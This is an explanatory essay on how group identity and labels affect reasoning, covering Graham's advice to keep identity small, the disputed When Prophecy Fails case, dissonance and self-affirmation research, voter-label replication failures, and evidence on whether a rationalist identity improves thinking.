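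Graham thinks people argue badly about anything that has become part of their identity, so he recommends having as few labels as possible. He contrasts a battle involving the countries of the people discussing it, which would probably start a political argument, with a Bronze Age battle, which probably wouldn't because "no one would know what side to be on". But most people also know much less about Bronze Age battles, so either familiarity or having a side could explain the difference. Separating these explanations requires two more kinds of example.

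| | People have a side | People have no side |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Masks in June 2020 | The Trojan War |
| Unfamiliar | Cohen's invented welfare scheme | The battle in Germany's Tollense valley, around 1250 BC |

The Trojan War is one of the best-known stories in the world, yet people can discuss whether the Greeks were in the wrong without quarrelling. Although Cohen's students had never heard of the welfare scheme, their support for it depended heavily on which party backed it. Judging by these examples, having a side matters more than familiarity, but the examples are hand-picked, and Cohen measured support rather than emotional investment.

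Singal (2020), in *Belief, Identity, Bias, And The Osmium Parable*, offers a thought experiment in which two groups hear the same news. Scientists announce that they got the atomic weight of the metal osmium slightly wrong. Most people shrug, but a cult whose whole way of life is based on the old figure is outraged. The example vividly illustrates loyalty, but it too fails to separate loyalty from familiarity, because the cult's members recite the figure before every meal.

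They are usually mixed up in real life too. People can't take a side without having heard that there are sides, and groups keep reminding their members of the issues they fight over. Familiarity may therefore help make an issue heated, even if it rarely does much by itself. If so, the argument's first premise is roughly true as a description, but wrong if it means that repetition alone creates the feeling. The conclusion doesn't depend on which cause is at work. Tom's anger about the speed limit is no better as evidence if he got it from his friends than if he just heard about the issue too often.

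### What to check when a feeling is strong

Some people go further and treat emotion as a sign of error. The writer Derek Sivers argues in *The more emotional the belief, the less likely it’s true* that someone with conclusive proof could point to it and wouldn't need to get upset. One of his readers replied that conclusive proof often isn't available. People also get upset about things that are true, as a mother might when her doctor won't take her child's symptoms seriously. If Tom would be equally angry whether or not the limit worked, the likelihood ratio of his anger is 1, and he should keep the odds he got from the traffic reports.

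Bacon advised people to be suspicious of whatever their mind "seizes and dwells upon with peculiar satisfaction", and to take extra care over it. This is good advice if suspicion means checking a belief rather than dropping it. Tom could start by asking where he heard that the limit causes traffic jams. If he has read it 12 times, always in the association's newsletter and always based on the same survey, he has only one piece of evidence. He could also ask whether he would be as angry if the association had proposed the limit.

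To judge whether an issue is important, he would have to compare it with issues he seldom hears about. The researcher in Scientific American cares about the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, but imagines her niece asking one day why she didn't work on depression, which affects twice as many women as men. She calls the list of issues she cares about as a woman "arbitrary".

A lack of feeling also needs checking. If Maria has read about the same dangerous junction every month for ten years, she may be quite sure it is dangerous but no longer angry that nobody has fixed it.

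## Movement labels and the advice to hold fewer of them

Maria joined the cycling campaign because she was sure one junction was dangerous. The campaign also wants to ban parking on main roads, charge cars to enter the town centre, cancel a planned bypass and close two streets to traffic. She had no opinion on these proposals when she joined. A year later she defends all of them, and if someone asks her why, she says she is a cyclist.

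Suppose Maria was 90 per cent sure about the junction and would have given each of the other four policies a 70 per cent chance of being a good idea if she had considered them separately. If the five are independent, the chance that the campaign is right about all five is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 22 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since people who understand junctions may also understand parking. It is also sensible to trust a group on subjects you haven't studied if it has been right about those you have. But if the bypass turns out to be a good idea, saying so will make Maria sound like less of a cyclist.

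Critics within effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, have made a similar complaint about the label "longtermist". Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Their view rests partly on two moral beliefs, that future people matter and that they matter about as much as people alive today. It also rests on two factual beliefs, that there could be an enormous number of future people and that people today can predictably help them. New evidence could overturn the factual beliefs, and someone who has become "a longtermist" may be slower to notice. People also come to associate the label with opinions that are common among longtermists but not part of the definition, such as that AI is the greatest threat to humanity. A newcomer who worries more about engineered diseases may quietly drop that view.

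The critics recommend naming the belief instead of the group. Others reply that this would rule out almost every label, including "atheist" and "effective altruist", and that someone who has carefully examined all four beliefs gains little by constantly reconsidering them.

### Coming to believe what one has said

People can also talk themselves into a belief without adopting a label. In *Cached Selves*, a 2009 LessWrong post, Salamon and Rayhawk argue that people infer what sort of person they are partly from what they remember saying and doing. A remark made to please friends can therefore turn into a conviction. An organiser who tells donors what they like to hear, even for a good cause, may end up believing it.

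Salamon and Rayhawk cite a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith, who paid people to tell others that a tedious task was interesting. People who got $20 still thought the task was boring, but those who got $1 were more likely to say later that they had found it interesting. Perhaps $1 was too little to explain why they had lied, so they decided they had meant it. In another study, fewer than one in five homeowners agreed to put a big, ugly "Drive Safely" sign in their yard, but 76 per cent agreed if they had accepted a three-inch sign two weeks earlier.

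Later studies of small first requests have usually found much weaker effects. In 2021, Salamon added a note to her post saying that most studies of priming, a related effect in which brief exposure to a word or image changes behaviour, had probably failed to replicate. She still used many of its suggestions but told readers not to treat the research as a reason to adopt them.

Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. In 2024, a large group of laboratories tested it by asking students to write essays in favour of higher tuition fees. The students' attitudes moved towards what they had written, but stressing that they were free to refuse made no difference, contrary to the theory's prediction. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a defence of the theory co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones,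 replies that even the students who supposedly had no choice felt fairly free. The students may also have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which requires no discomfort. Under either explanation, someone who writes a campaign's leaflets would come to agree with them more.

Salamon and Rayhawk list possible defences without quite recommending them. People can avoid petitions, publish anonymously, or warn their friends that they often change their minds. Someone persuaded by a political platform can say "I'm someone who changes my opinions based on conversation and reasoning" instead of naming the party. People can also adjust for the influence of those around them, for instance by trusting their own views on AI a little less after months with enthusiasts.

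### A flood that never came

*When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the classic case of a group holding on to a disproved belief. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that extraterrestrials had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it struck. The three psychologists joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

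No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, followers who had avoided publicity now telephoned newspapers and tried to win converts. The psychologists thought these followers had given up too much to admit a mistake and so eased the conflict by persuading others to agree with them.

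They expected this only under five conditions. The believers must be deeply convinced, have taken steps that are hard to undo, and have made a prediction specific enough to fail. They must also recognise that it has failed, and have the support of fellow believers. The last condition makes the book relevant to group loyalty, since it implies that an isolated believer would probably give up.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared this story with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the time, and found that the group had been recruiting all along. Martin had reported several messages from aliens telling her to spread the word, and she had tried to convert local schoolchildren. *When Prophecy Fails* says that none of the more than 50 recipients of one announcement published it, but a magazine printed it in September 1954.

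The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. The psychologists included this in a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had missed an earlier appointment, Martin lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half. They used that visit to illustrate the group's new zeal.

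The most damaging evidence concerns the night the saucers failed to appear. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. He mocked Martin's first explanation for their absence and went outside. Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with doubt and asked for help. Laughead told him about everything he had given up and said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

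### What is left of the case

Kelly's evidence makes it hard to believe that the failed prophecy led a secretive group to start recruiting. The famous scenes also can't show how believers behave when left alone, because one of the researchers prompted them. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group's members.

Other groups have mostly not behaved as the book describes. Kelly cites a study of Pentecostals who expected an apocalypse and did not start recruiting when it didn't happen, and another of a Baha'i group that lost members and conviction. He also argues that researchers have overestimated how often groups survive failed prophecies, because the groups that collapse leave fewer traces.

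Kelly also claims that the belief died, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 1955, Martin told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly counts Martin's statement as recanting, but it could also have been a way to avoid admitting she was wrong. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally gave up the prophecy, and the couple and Martin all went on studying messages from aliens. Aaron Gulyas, a historian quoted by The Debrief, thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how their commitment to UFOs deepened.

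Kelly answers that the book was about belief in the failed prophecy, not belief in aliens. That is a fair criticism of the book, but the difference matters for group identity because the most committed members seem to have dropped the prediction while still seeing themselves as people whom aliens talked to. The less committed often just left. According to the book, 18 of the 33 people who attended meetings in Michigan could hardly be called members.

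Dissonance theory rests on more than this one case. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* cites thousands of later experiments, including a 1975 study in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who accepted the article as genuine then reported stronger belief in his divinity. However, they were not randomly assigned to accept it, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

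On LessWrong, readers of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* discussed whether the psychologists were themselves an example of their theory. One objected that a few authors fabricating evidence to advance their careers is very different from many people sticking with a prediction that anyone can see has failed.

### Leaving a movement, and wanting to belong to one

One of Martin's younger followers said they felt let down because "we wanted action and nothing happened". *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist* (Sotala, 2024) gives a similar reason for leaving a very different movement. Transhumanists hope that technology will free people from limits such as ageing. Identifying as one had given Sotala hope that nanotechnology would bring material abundance and that AI would solve most other problems, including his own.

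Over time, little seemed to be happening, and he felt he couldn't contribute much. He spent several years on AI strategy research, which he found depressing. Therapy and attention to his actual circumstances helped his anxiety more than hope about AI did. He also came to think that AI would more likely end badly. He describes the identity as an "emotional strategy" that had stopped being useful.

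By this account, a refutation of transhumanism was not his main reason for giving up the label. In 2009, while he still called himself a transhumanist, he had described how members pass from excitement to disillusionment. At first they spend hundreds of hours reading and try to tell everyone they know. Later they notice the same people rehearsing the same arguments for the fifteenth time. After that, some drop the label and others do something more useful for the cause.

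First Things' *A Transumanist Loses That New Time Religion* quotes Justice De Thezier, who founded the Quebec Transhumanist Association, as saying that he had put so much time and energy into the movement that he had "willingly blinded" himself to its flaws. An experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science found something similar on a small scale. People who had worked hard to get into a dull discussion group overlooked how dull it was, while those who had got in easily could see it. Stories of leaving a movement still call for some caution, because people who have changed their minds have a reason to describe their former selves as blind.

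Eric Neyman thinks the label "effective altruist" improved his behaviour. He accepted the case for effective altruism in his first year at university but gave nothing to charity. As a graduate student he joined a local group and began wanting to feel like a real effective altruist. Some members put a light-bulb emoji beside their names online, and he wanted to deserve one. He then donated a few per cent of his income in a year and planned to work up to 10 per cent.

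Neyman also used to identify as a neoliberal, meaning a member of an online community that favours markets and more housebuilding. He already thought more housing would be good for the world, but he disliked living in dense neighbourhoods. Once he felt part of the group, he voted for a candidate who wanted to build more homes where he lived. In both cases, belonging made him want to do what he already thought he should do.

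### Graham's argument, step by step

The advice to have few labels is mostly associated with Graham, whose 2009 essay reasons roughly as follows:

1. Online discussions of religion and politics tend to go badly, while discussions of baking or the programming language JavaScript usually don't.
2. This isn't because religious and political questions have no answers, since some of them do.
3. The difference is that people build identities around religion and politics.
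4. People can't argue fruitfully about something that is part of their identity.
5. So they can't think clearly about it either.
6. So, other things being equal, people should let as few things into their identity as possible.

Graham supports the third step by noting that some people can discuss a topic calmly while others can't. Programmers can usefully compare two languages until someone who identifies with one of them joins in, and some people can't safely discuss Ford and Chevrolet trucks. This is a good reason to think the topic alone isn't to blame. But he also mentions that people feel they need some expertise to comment on JavaScript, while on religion "everyone's an expert". That could spoil a discussion by itself, because a thread that anyone feels qualified to join will attract more people who know little about the subject.

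The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Graham defends by saying that people are partisan about their identity "by definition". If so, the step is true but not very useful, because anyone who stays fair-minded about a subject doesn't count as having it in their identity. If identity instead means how people see themselves, as it does in psychology, the step is a factual claim that needs evidence.

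The fifth step moves from arguing to thinking. People can argue one thing and think another, because an argument usually has an audience. Tom might defend the drivers' association all evening in front of Maria, then admit to himself on the way home that she had a point.

### Whether people can think clearly about who they are

Graham's claim is too strong as he states it. Conspiracy believers moved towards the facts in conversation with a language model even when the theory was important to their identity. People could still read tables when the answer didn't suit their politics, though somewhat less accurately. Sotala's description of transhumanism is another counterexample, though only an anecdote.

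It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people tend to be somewhat less accurate on questions where their group has taken a side. That is still a reason not to collect labels carelessly. But if a label reduces accuracy only a little, it may be worth having for other reasons. Graham allows for this with the words "all other things being equal".

People who identify with a group may also know more about it. A nurse may hate hearing that her hospital is badly run, but she knows more about its wards than an indifferent visitor does.

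Refusing a label can distort judgement too. The writer Sarah Constantin grew up hearing about Rosalind Franklin, whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA, as part of a sermon about women in science. Constantin was a woman and a scientist but thought of such stories as a genre that wasn't hers, so it took her years to appreciate what Franklin had achieved. She suggests that people who don't identify as feminists may similarly hear "sexual harassment" as a feminist slogan and overlook the serious harm it describes.

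### Discounting a label, or holding it lightly

People can't drop every label. In *Beware Identity*, the economist Robin Hanson lists some of his own, including white, male, American, homeowner and parent. He doesn't want any of them to influence his beliefs on balance, except by affecting how he looks for the truth. He suggests watching for this influence. For example, a homeowner who opposes new flats could ask whether equally well-informed tenants agree.

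Hanson quotes an earlier essay in which Graham says that children can later change their minds about almost anything their parents tell them, but not about belonging to a group. Similarly, a reader of Hanson's post had come to see being a radical leftist as part of who he was, and he could assess those views rationally only after he stopped seeing himself that way. He now advises people to treat their views as descriptions of the world, not of themselves.

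Julia Galef's advice in *The Scout Mindset* (2021) is milder. She recommends holding an identity lightly, which still lets a person say "I'm a vegan" or "I'm a Democrat". *When beliefs become identities, truth-seeking becomes hard* explains that such a person treats the label as shorthand for a collection of beliefs and keeps track of which ones they hold. Maria, for example, would call herself a cyclist who hasn't made up her mind about the bypass.

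Galef also lists warning signs that a belief has become an identity, such as annoyance when someone criticises an ideology or pleasure when its opponents are humiliated. One of her tests is whether a person can explain an opponent's view so well that others would take them for a believer. Passing this test shows that someone understands the other side, but not that they weigh its evidence fairly.

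### Reasons to keep some labels

HxLibraries' *Hold your identity up to the light* rejects Galef's advice, arguing that identity provides a sense of purpose, company and peace of mind. In *Scout Mindset*, a mostly favourable review, Krycho also thinks Galef dwells too much on the problems of strongly held identities.

Neyman's experience is a better argument for labels because it involves behaviour. Many people agree that they should give more to charity but don't. If wanting to be a real effective altruist gets them to give more, the label is useful. He acknowledges that it would have worked just as well for a bad cause, and adds that tribalism can lead people to defend their own side regardless of who is right.

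Some people think that trying to detach oneself from an identity can do harm, as in Gordon Seidoh Worley's 2021 LessWrong post "Forcing yourself to keep your identity small is self-harm". Sotala's story gives some reason for concern, because transhumanism had been keeping his anxiety at bay. If he had given it up before finding something better, he might have been less happy without thinking any more clearly. But there is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

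Another possibility is to have more identities. Helvellyn, a member of an effective altruism forum, keeps several so that a challenge to one feels less threatening. In the 1980s, the psychologist Patricia Linville proposed that people who see themselves in many different ways cope better with setbacks, but later studies gave this only mixed support.

HxLibraries describes the work of the political theorist Christopher Beem, who recommends identities that cut across party lines. These protect people only if the groups they belong to disagree. Suppose Tom also belongs to a parents' group that supports the speed limit. Opposing the limit still earns him £500 worth of goodwill from the drivers, but it loses him £400 worth from the parents, so the social value of the belief falls to £100. Joining a classic car club that also opposed the limit would make matters worse, because it would raise that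 value again.

Keeping one's identity small can itself become a badge of group membership. Neyman removed the globe emoji that marked him as a neoliberal because being so attached to it made him feel like a bad rationalist, though he would have liked to say it was because the label was clouding his judgement about policy. The decision may well have been right, but his loyalty to the rationalist group had led him to care less about the neoliberal one.

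### Making people feel secure before correcting them

If people reject facts because the facts threaten their self-image, it might help to strengthen their self-image first. This is the idea behind self-affirmation, which Claude Steele proposed in the 1980s. In a typical experiment, people choose a value that matters to them, such as family or friendship, and write for a few minutes about why. A comparison group writes about a value that matters less to them. Both groups then read something unwelcome on another subject, such as evidence against their view of the death penalty. The first group should accept it more easily, because being wrong about the death penalty matters less to people who have just been reminded that they are good friends, for example.

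Early results were encouraging. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, who later ran the welfare experiments, reported with Joshua Aronson and Steele that affirmed participants were more persuaded by evidence against their views on capital punishment and more critical of someone who argued for their side on abortion. The second result suggests that affirmed participants weren't simply in a more agreeable mood.

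In a 2007 paper, Cohen and colleagues found that affirmation could make people's judgements of a report criticising American foreign policy depend less on their politics. This happened only when the researchers had drawn attention to identity, not when they had emphasised being rational.

Later tests in politics were disappointing. In 2022, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues published studies by separate research teams that had used different affirmation exercises. The teams consistently found little effect on attitudes to policies, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracy theories or hostility to the other party. Not all of them repeated the original experiments exactly, so the early results could still hold in the conditions Cohen studied. But an exercise that works only in those conditions would be of little use to a newspaper or a health department.

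Self-affirmation has done somewhat better with health advice. In 2015, Tracy Epton and colleagues combined experiments in which people affirmed themselves before reading about risks such as smoking. The average effect was 0.17 standard deviations on acceptance of the message and 0.32 on later behaviour. Both effects are small but could matter across many people. A smoker has a personal reason to feel threatened by reading that smoking causes cancer, whereas many partisans may find a fact about unemployment much less threatening.

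That would also explain why affirmation does so little in politics. Most people already move towards the facts when someone corrects them, so there may not be much defensiveness to remove. In experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2019, showing people the facts in a graph reduced their misperceptions, while affirmation had no consistent effect.

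## How calling oneself a rationalist might improve thinking

Self-affirmation is meant to make people feel good about something else before they hear that they are wrong. In 2010, Kaj Sotala suggested the more direct approach of making them feel good about admitting it. He posted the idea on LessWrong, where many readers already called themselves rationalists.

LessWrong is a website for people who want to reason better. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started it in 2009, after writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Robin Hanson. Its best-known texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays by Yudkowsky on probability, cognitive biases and the philosophy of science. Members vote posts and comments up or down, and many meet in person. Salamon and Galef helped found a related organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning in workshops. According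 to *2012 Survey Results* (2012), 1,195 people answered the site's survey that year, about half of them "lurkers", who mostly read without posting.

### Pride in changing one's mind

Sotala started from the early reports that people accept unwelcome facts more easily when they feel secure. He inferred that the hardest beliefs to give up are those that provide much of a person's self-esteem, such as when someone has built an identity around the evils of capitalism or socialism. He doubted that teaching people about biases would be enough, since they could use the lesson mainly to find fault with their opponents. But a person can also take pride in changing their mind, and Sotala said he did. Admitting a mistake still hurt, but he also felt good about having managed it. When everyone in a group found something obvious, he took that as a warning.

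Suppose that if Tom admits the speed limit works, he will lose goodwill from his friends that he values at £500 and feel embarrassment he would pay £100 to avoid. If he values proving that he follows the evidence at £150, his pride outweighs the embarrassment but is far too small to make up for the lost goodwill. He therefore also needs friends who share his pride, or at least don't punish him for it.

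A reader called Vladimir_M replied that many people already have this identity and it hasn't helped. They pride themselves on critical thinking and questioning authority, and take offence if anyone doubts it, but they repeat respectable opinions and never criticise anything their own circle holds sacred. Another reader agreed that conspiracy theorists often talk the most about questioning authority. He suspected this was partly because people learn that critical thinking is good without learning how to do it.

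Sotala accepted that promoting the identity alone could never work, and said that people also needed the tools. This makes the proposal much more plausible, because Kunda found that wanting to be right helps only people who know a better method. Training would teach them that method, and the identity would give them a motive to use it. Tools also make the identity harder to fake, because anyone can claim to question authority, but a person who writes down a probability before seeing the result may find out that they were wrong.

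The original argument has also weakened since 2010, because people in later experiments were less defensive about political corrections than early results had suggested. Admitting a mistake may therefore hurt less than Sotala assumed, so pride would have less pain to offset.

### An identity that commits people to a method

Graham makes an exception for scientists in a footnote to his advice about labels. A scientist is committed to following the evidence, not to believing in natural selection in the way a biblical literalist is committed to rejecting it. He compares calling oneself a scientist to putting a sign in a cupboard that says "this cupboard must be kept empty". The sign is technically in the cupboard but takes up none of the space. "Rationalist", in the broad sense of someone who aspires to reason well, could be the same kind of label.

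In *Use Your Identity Carefully* (2013), Ben Landau-Taylor recommends choosing some identities on purpose. He agrees with Graham that identity gets in the way of believing what the evidence supports, but thinks it can help people do what they already believe they should. He spent months coming to see himself as someone who makes events happen. Now, when he wishes people were doing something, he starts organising it, whether a tree-climbing trip or a large gathering in Boston. But he also used to see himself as someone who didn't wear jeans, and couldn't bring himself to wear them even when he knew they were appropriate. He compares identity to a bandsaw, useful but dangerous, and thinks most identities do more harm than good.

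Landau-Taylor's distinction between beliefs and actions is useful, but gathering evidence is also an action. Tom could see himself as someone who reads the other side's best report before speaking at a meeting. That identity would require him to read the report but leave his conclusion about the speed limit open. A rationalist identity made up of habits like this would satisfy both Graham and Landau-Taylor.

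It is less clear that a real community can keep its label free of conclusions. One LessWrong member imagined a group called the Learnies, who set out to become unusually good at discovering things. If they succeed, they will believe some things that nobody else does yet, for example that a certain mould cures infections. People will then associate the mould with the Learnies. The member worried that the group's name would give it an unfair advantage in arguments about the mould, because its opponents would seem to be against learning. Within the group, a Learnie who doubts the mould may also start to look like a bad Learnie.

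The word "rationalist" has similarly become associated with particular opinions. Many members of the LessWrong community think that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Yudkowsky has long argued, although good reasoning doesn't by definition require that belief. Survey respondents with closer ties to the site were also more likely to be libertarians and less likely to be socialists. This difference depended almost entirely on how long people had been in the community, and the member who analysed it guessed that the early readers had come from Overcoming Bias, a relatively libertarian blog. If so, the group's politics partly reflect where it recruited. Some members prefer to call themselves "aspiring rationalists", which doesn't imply that they have succeeded in being rational.

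Scientists have the same problem to a lesser degree. A biologist who rejected evolution would lose standing among her colleagues, whatever being a biologist officially requires her to believe. They would usually be right to think less of her work, so a label that comes to imply certain conclusions can still be useful if the group reached them by a good method. But if a biologist would lose standing by disagreeing, her colleagues can't count her agreement as independent evidence.

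### Whether a label changes what people do

A rationalist identity can help in the way Sotala hoped only if it changes how people behave, not just how they describe themselves. The most famous evidence that a label can change behaviour comes from experiments on voting that Christopher Bryan and three colleagues published in 2011. They gave people a ten-question survey just before an election. Some people read questions about being "a voter", while others read the same questions about "voting". The researchers thought the noun would make people see voting as part of who they are.

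In the first experiment, 34 people rated their interest in registering to vote on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.4 with the noun and 3.4 with the verb. The other two experiments measured turnout from official records. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was 95.5 per cent with the noun and 81.8 per cent with the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey a year later, it was 89.9 and 79.0 per cent respectively.

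These effects are very large for a change of wording. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, note that a typical piece of non-partisan mail raises turnout by about half a percentage point, and phone calls from volunteers by about three. They tested the same questions by telephone on nearly 4,500 registered voters before the 2014 primary elections in three states. Turnout was 30.1 per cent with the noun and 31.1 per cent with the verb, and an ordinary reminder about the election worked better than either.

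Three of the original researchers objected that the wording should work only in a prominent, closely fought election, when people care about being voters. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) added in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* that researchers who repeat an experiment can make choices that hide a real effect. They reported finding the effect in Gerber's own data. Replication Index's *Christopher J Bryan claims replicators p hack to get non significant results* (2019) instead blamed such choices for the original results.

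Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, ran a new experiment that was more useful than this argument. They committed to their analysis in advance and tested 2,219 registered voters online on the day before the highly prominent 2016 presidential election. Turnout was 75.9 per cent with the noun, 78.5 per cent with the verb, and 77.8 per cent among people who had answered questions about shopping. The noun also did no better in closely fought states taken together. It seemed to raise turnout by 11 points in Ohio and lower it by 10 in California, but results from groups of 100 to 150 people can be expected to vary this much. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, argue more generally that there is only a fragile case that trivial stimuli easily sway voters.

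In the 2016 paper, Gerber and colleagues found that the noun led people to rate voting more positively on seven of the ten survey questions but didn't make them more likely to vote. The label "rationalist" may similarly lead people to speak more warmly about evidence without leading them to look at any more of it.

The failed experiments don't show that identities never affect behaviour. A few nouns in a survey are different from an identity that someone has cultivated for months, as Landau-Taylor did, or that friends reinforce, as Eric Neyman's fellow effective altruists did when he began giving to charity. But the evidence for those identities is mostly people's own stories, and people may have adopted the label because they were already changing.

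### Whether people who value evidence have better beliefs

A rationalist identity is supposed to encourage what the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and to weigh it fairly. Researchers usually measure it by asking people in a questionnaire how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Disagreeing with that statement raises a person's score.

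Stanovich and Toplak (2023) review 25 years of research, much of it their own, in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking did better on all 20 of their tests of rational thinking, which cover topics such as probability and overconfidence. On 17 of the tests, the scores still predicted performance after controlling for cognitive ability. High scorers were also less superstitious, with correlations of about −0.4 to −0.6 in the later studies, and somewhat less likely to believe conspiracy theories.

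The one large exception is myside bias, the tendency to judge and produce evidence in favour of one's own convictions. People who score high on actively open-minded thinking are no better than others at avoiding it. In one study of views on climate change, liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more than those with low scores, though another study did not find this. Stanovich and Toplak call high scorers' myside bias "disconcerting" because avoiding this bias is close to the definition of actively open-minded thinking.

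Convictions may be much harder to set aside than ordinary beliefs. If someone told you that roses on another planet were always brown, you would accept it easily, but you would argue if they told you that left-handed people there were morally inferior. A person who is biased on one subject also isn't especially likely to be biased on another, so it may make more sense to ask which beliefs resist evidence than which people do. If that is right, being a rationalist in general could do little for someone's thinking about the few subjects they care about most.

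The questionnaire is also flawed because people interpret "belief" differently. A secular person who agrees that beliefs should change with the evidence may be thinking of something like a preference for Pepsi over Coke, while a religious person may be thinking of God. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak had studied open-mindedness for decades and used such questions for years. Their delay in noticing the flaw is a good example of selective effort, since they admit that they would have spotted it sooner if it had made secular people like themselves look bad.

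*Cognitive styles and psi* describes a similar limit. Across all participants, those who scored higher on open-minded thinking were less likely to believe in psychic phenomena. Within the groups already involved with such phenomena, the scores had almost no relation to belief, though this may be partly because people in those groups differed less from one another.

How people value rationality also seems to matter. In 2016, Tomas Ståhl and colleagues distinguished two attitudes. Some people think it is important that their own beliefs rest on logic and evidence. Others also moralise rationality, meaning that they see irrationality as a moral failing. The moralisers were keener to see people punished for forming beliefs irrationally.

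Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, measured both attitudes in two American samples of 470 and 512 people. Participants also rated how much they agreed with the 17 scientific and pseudoscientific claims that Pennycook's team had used. The table shows how strongly each attitude correlated with accepting the scientific view in each sample.

| | Valuing rationality for oneself | Moralising rationality |
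|---|---|---|
| All 17 claims | 0.30 and 0.37 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Politically charged science | 0.33 and 0.35 | 0.17 and 0.24 |
| Scepticism about alternative medicine | 0.17 and 0.24 | −0.01 and 0.04 |

People who personally valued being rational were more likely to hold scientifically supported beliefs. People who saw rationality as a moral issue were only slightly more likely to hold such beliefs about politically charged science, and no more likely to hold them about alternative medicine. They were no better at puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and in the second sample they were slightly worse. A rationalist identity could encourage either attitude, but only personally valuing rationality looks useful here.

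Yilmaz and Ståhl expected good reasoning to help most when people also wanted to be rational. The combined samples supported this, but the effect was small, and for politically charged science it appeared only in the first sample. Across both samples, liberals who were better at the puzzles agreed more with the scientific view on those subjects, while conservatives who were better at them agreed less. The first sample showed some signs that valuing rationality reversed this among conservatives, but the second didn't confirm it. These results are all correlations, so they can't show that coming to value rationality would change anyone's beliefs.

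The most hopeful finding is that curiosity about science, unlike scientific knowledge, was not linked to a wider political gap over climate change. In 2017, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported on a measure of how much people enjoy science for its own sake, based partly on behavior such as choosing to read a science story over one about sport or entertainment. Among both liberals and conservatives, more curious people saw greater risks from climate change, although a gap between the two groups remained.

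Kahan's team also offered people a choice between two news stories about the climate, one supporting each side, and varied which headline presented its finding as a surprise. Less curious people mostly chose the story that suited their politics. More curious people tended to choose the surprising one, even when it favoured the other side. This is close to what Sotala wanted, but curious people read the unwelcome report because it might be interesting, and don't need to feel proud of having read it. The study compared people who already differed in curiosity, so it can't show that trying to be curious would make anyone less partisan.

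### Whether the group rewards people for changing their minds

Tom would find it easier to change his mind if his friends admired him for it. When LessWrong readers discussed Sotala's post, one proposed a general rule of respecting people who change their minds on serious subjects, even if you disagree with the change. Others replied that LessWrong already did this, and one cited a comment in which he had admitted he was wrong, which received ten upvotes.

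That is a real incentive, and a rare one, since changing one's mind looks like weakness in most of public life. But a few members' impressions are weak evidence, and such votes reward announcing a change of mind, which is a sign of good reasoning only if the new view fits the evidence better than the old one. People could also exploit the rule, as the reader who proposed it acknowledged. The easiest way to earn approval is to give up an opinion that nobody in the group cares about. To find out whether the norm protects accuracy, someone would have to compare the votes for members who move towards the group's favourite conclusions with those for members who move away from them.

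### How LessWrong readers do on tests of bias

The Center for Applied Rationality put five questions about reasoning errors on the 2012 survey, and about 1,100 people answered at least one. In one of them, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

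The Center compared the third of respondents with the closest ties to LessWrong to the third with the loosest ties, judging closeness by things like how much they had read and whether they went to meetings. The table shows the share who chose the better answer.

| Question | Earlier studies | Loosest ties | Closest ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one | 13% | 31% | 58% |
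| Whether a small or large hospital has more days with over 60% girls born (the small one) | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Whether to take $55 now or $75 in 60 days (waiting) | about 47% | 90% | 93% |

On a fourth question, about choosing a migraine drug, people with close ties were more likely to choose the answer that suggested less bias, though neither of the main options was clearly right. The fifth tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. People got a random number and then guessed the height of the tallest redwood tree. Among Americans, a number higher by 100 raised the average guess by 14 feet, compared with roughly 30 to 55 feet in earlier studies. On this question, the people with the closest ties did no better than the others, and if anything slightly worse.

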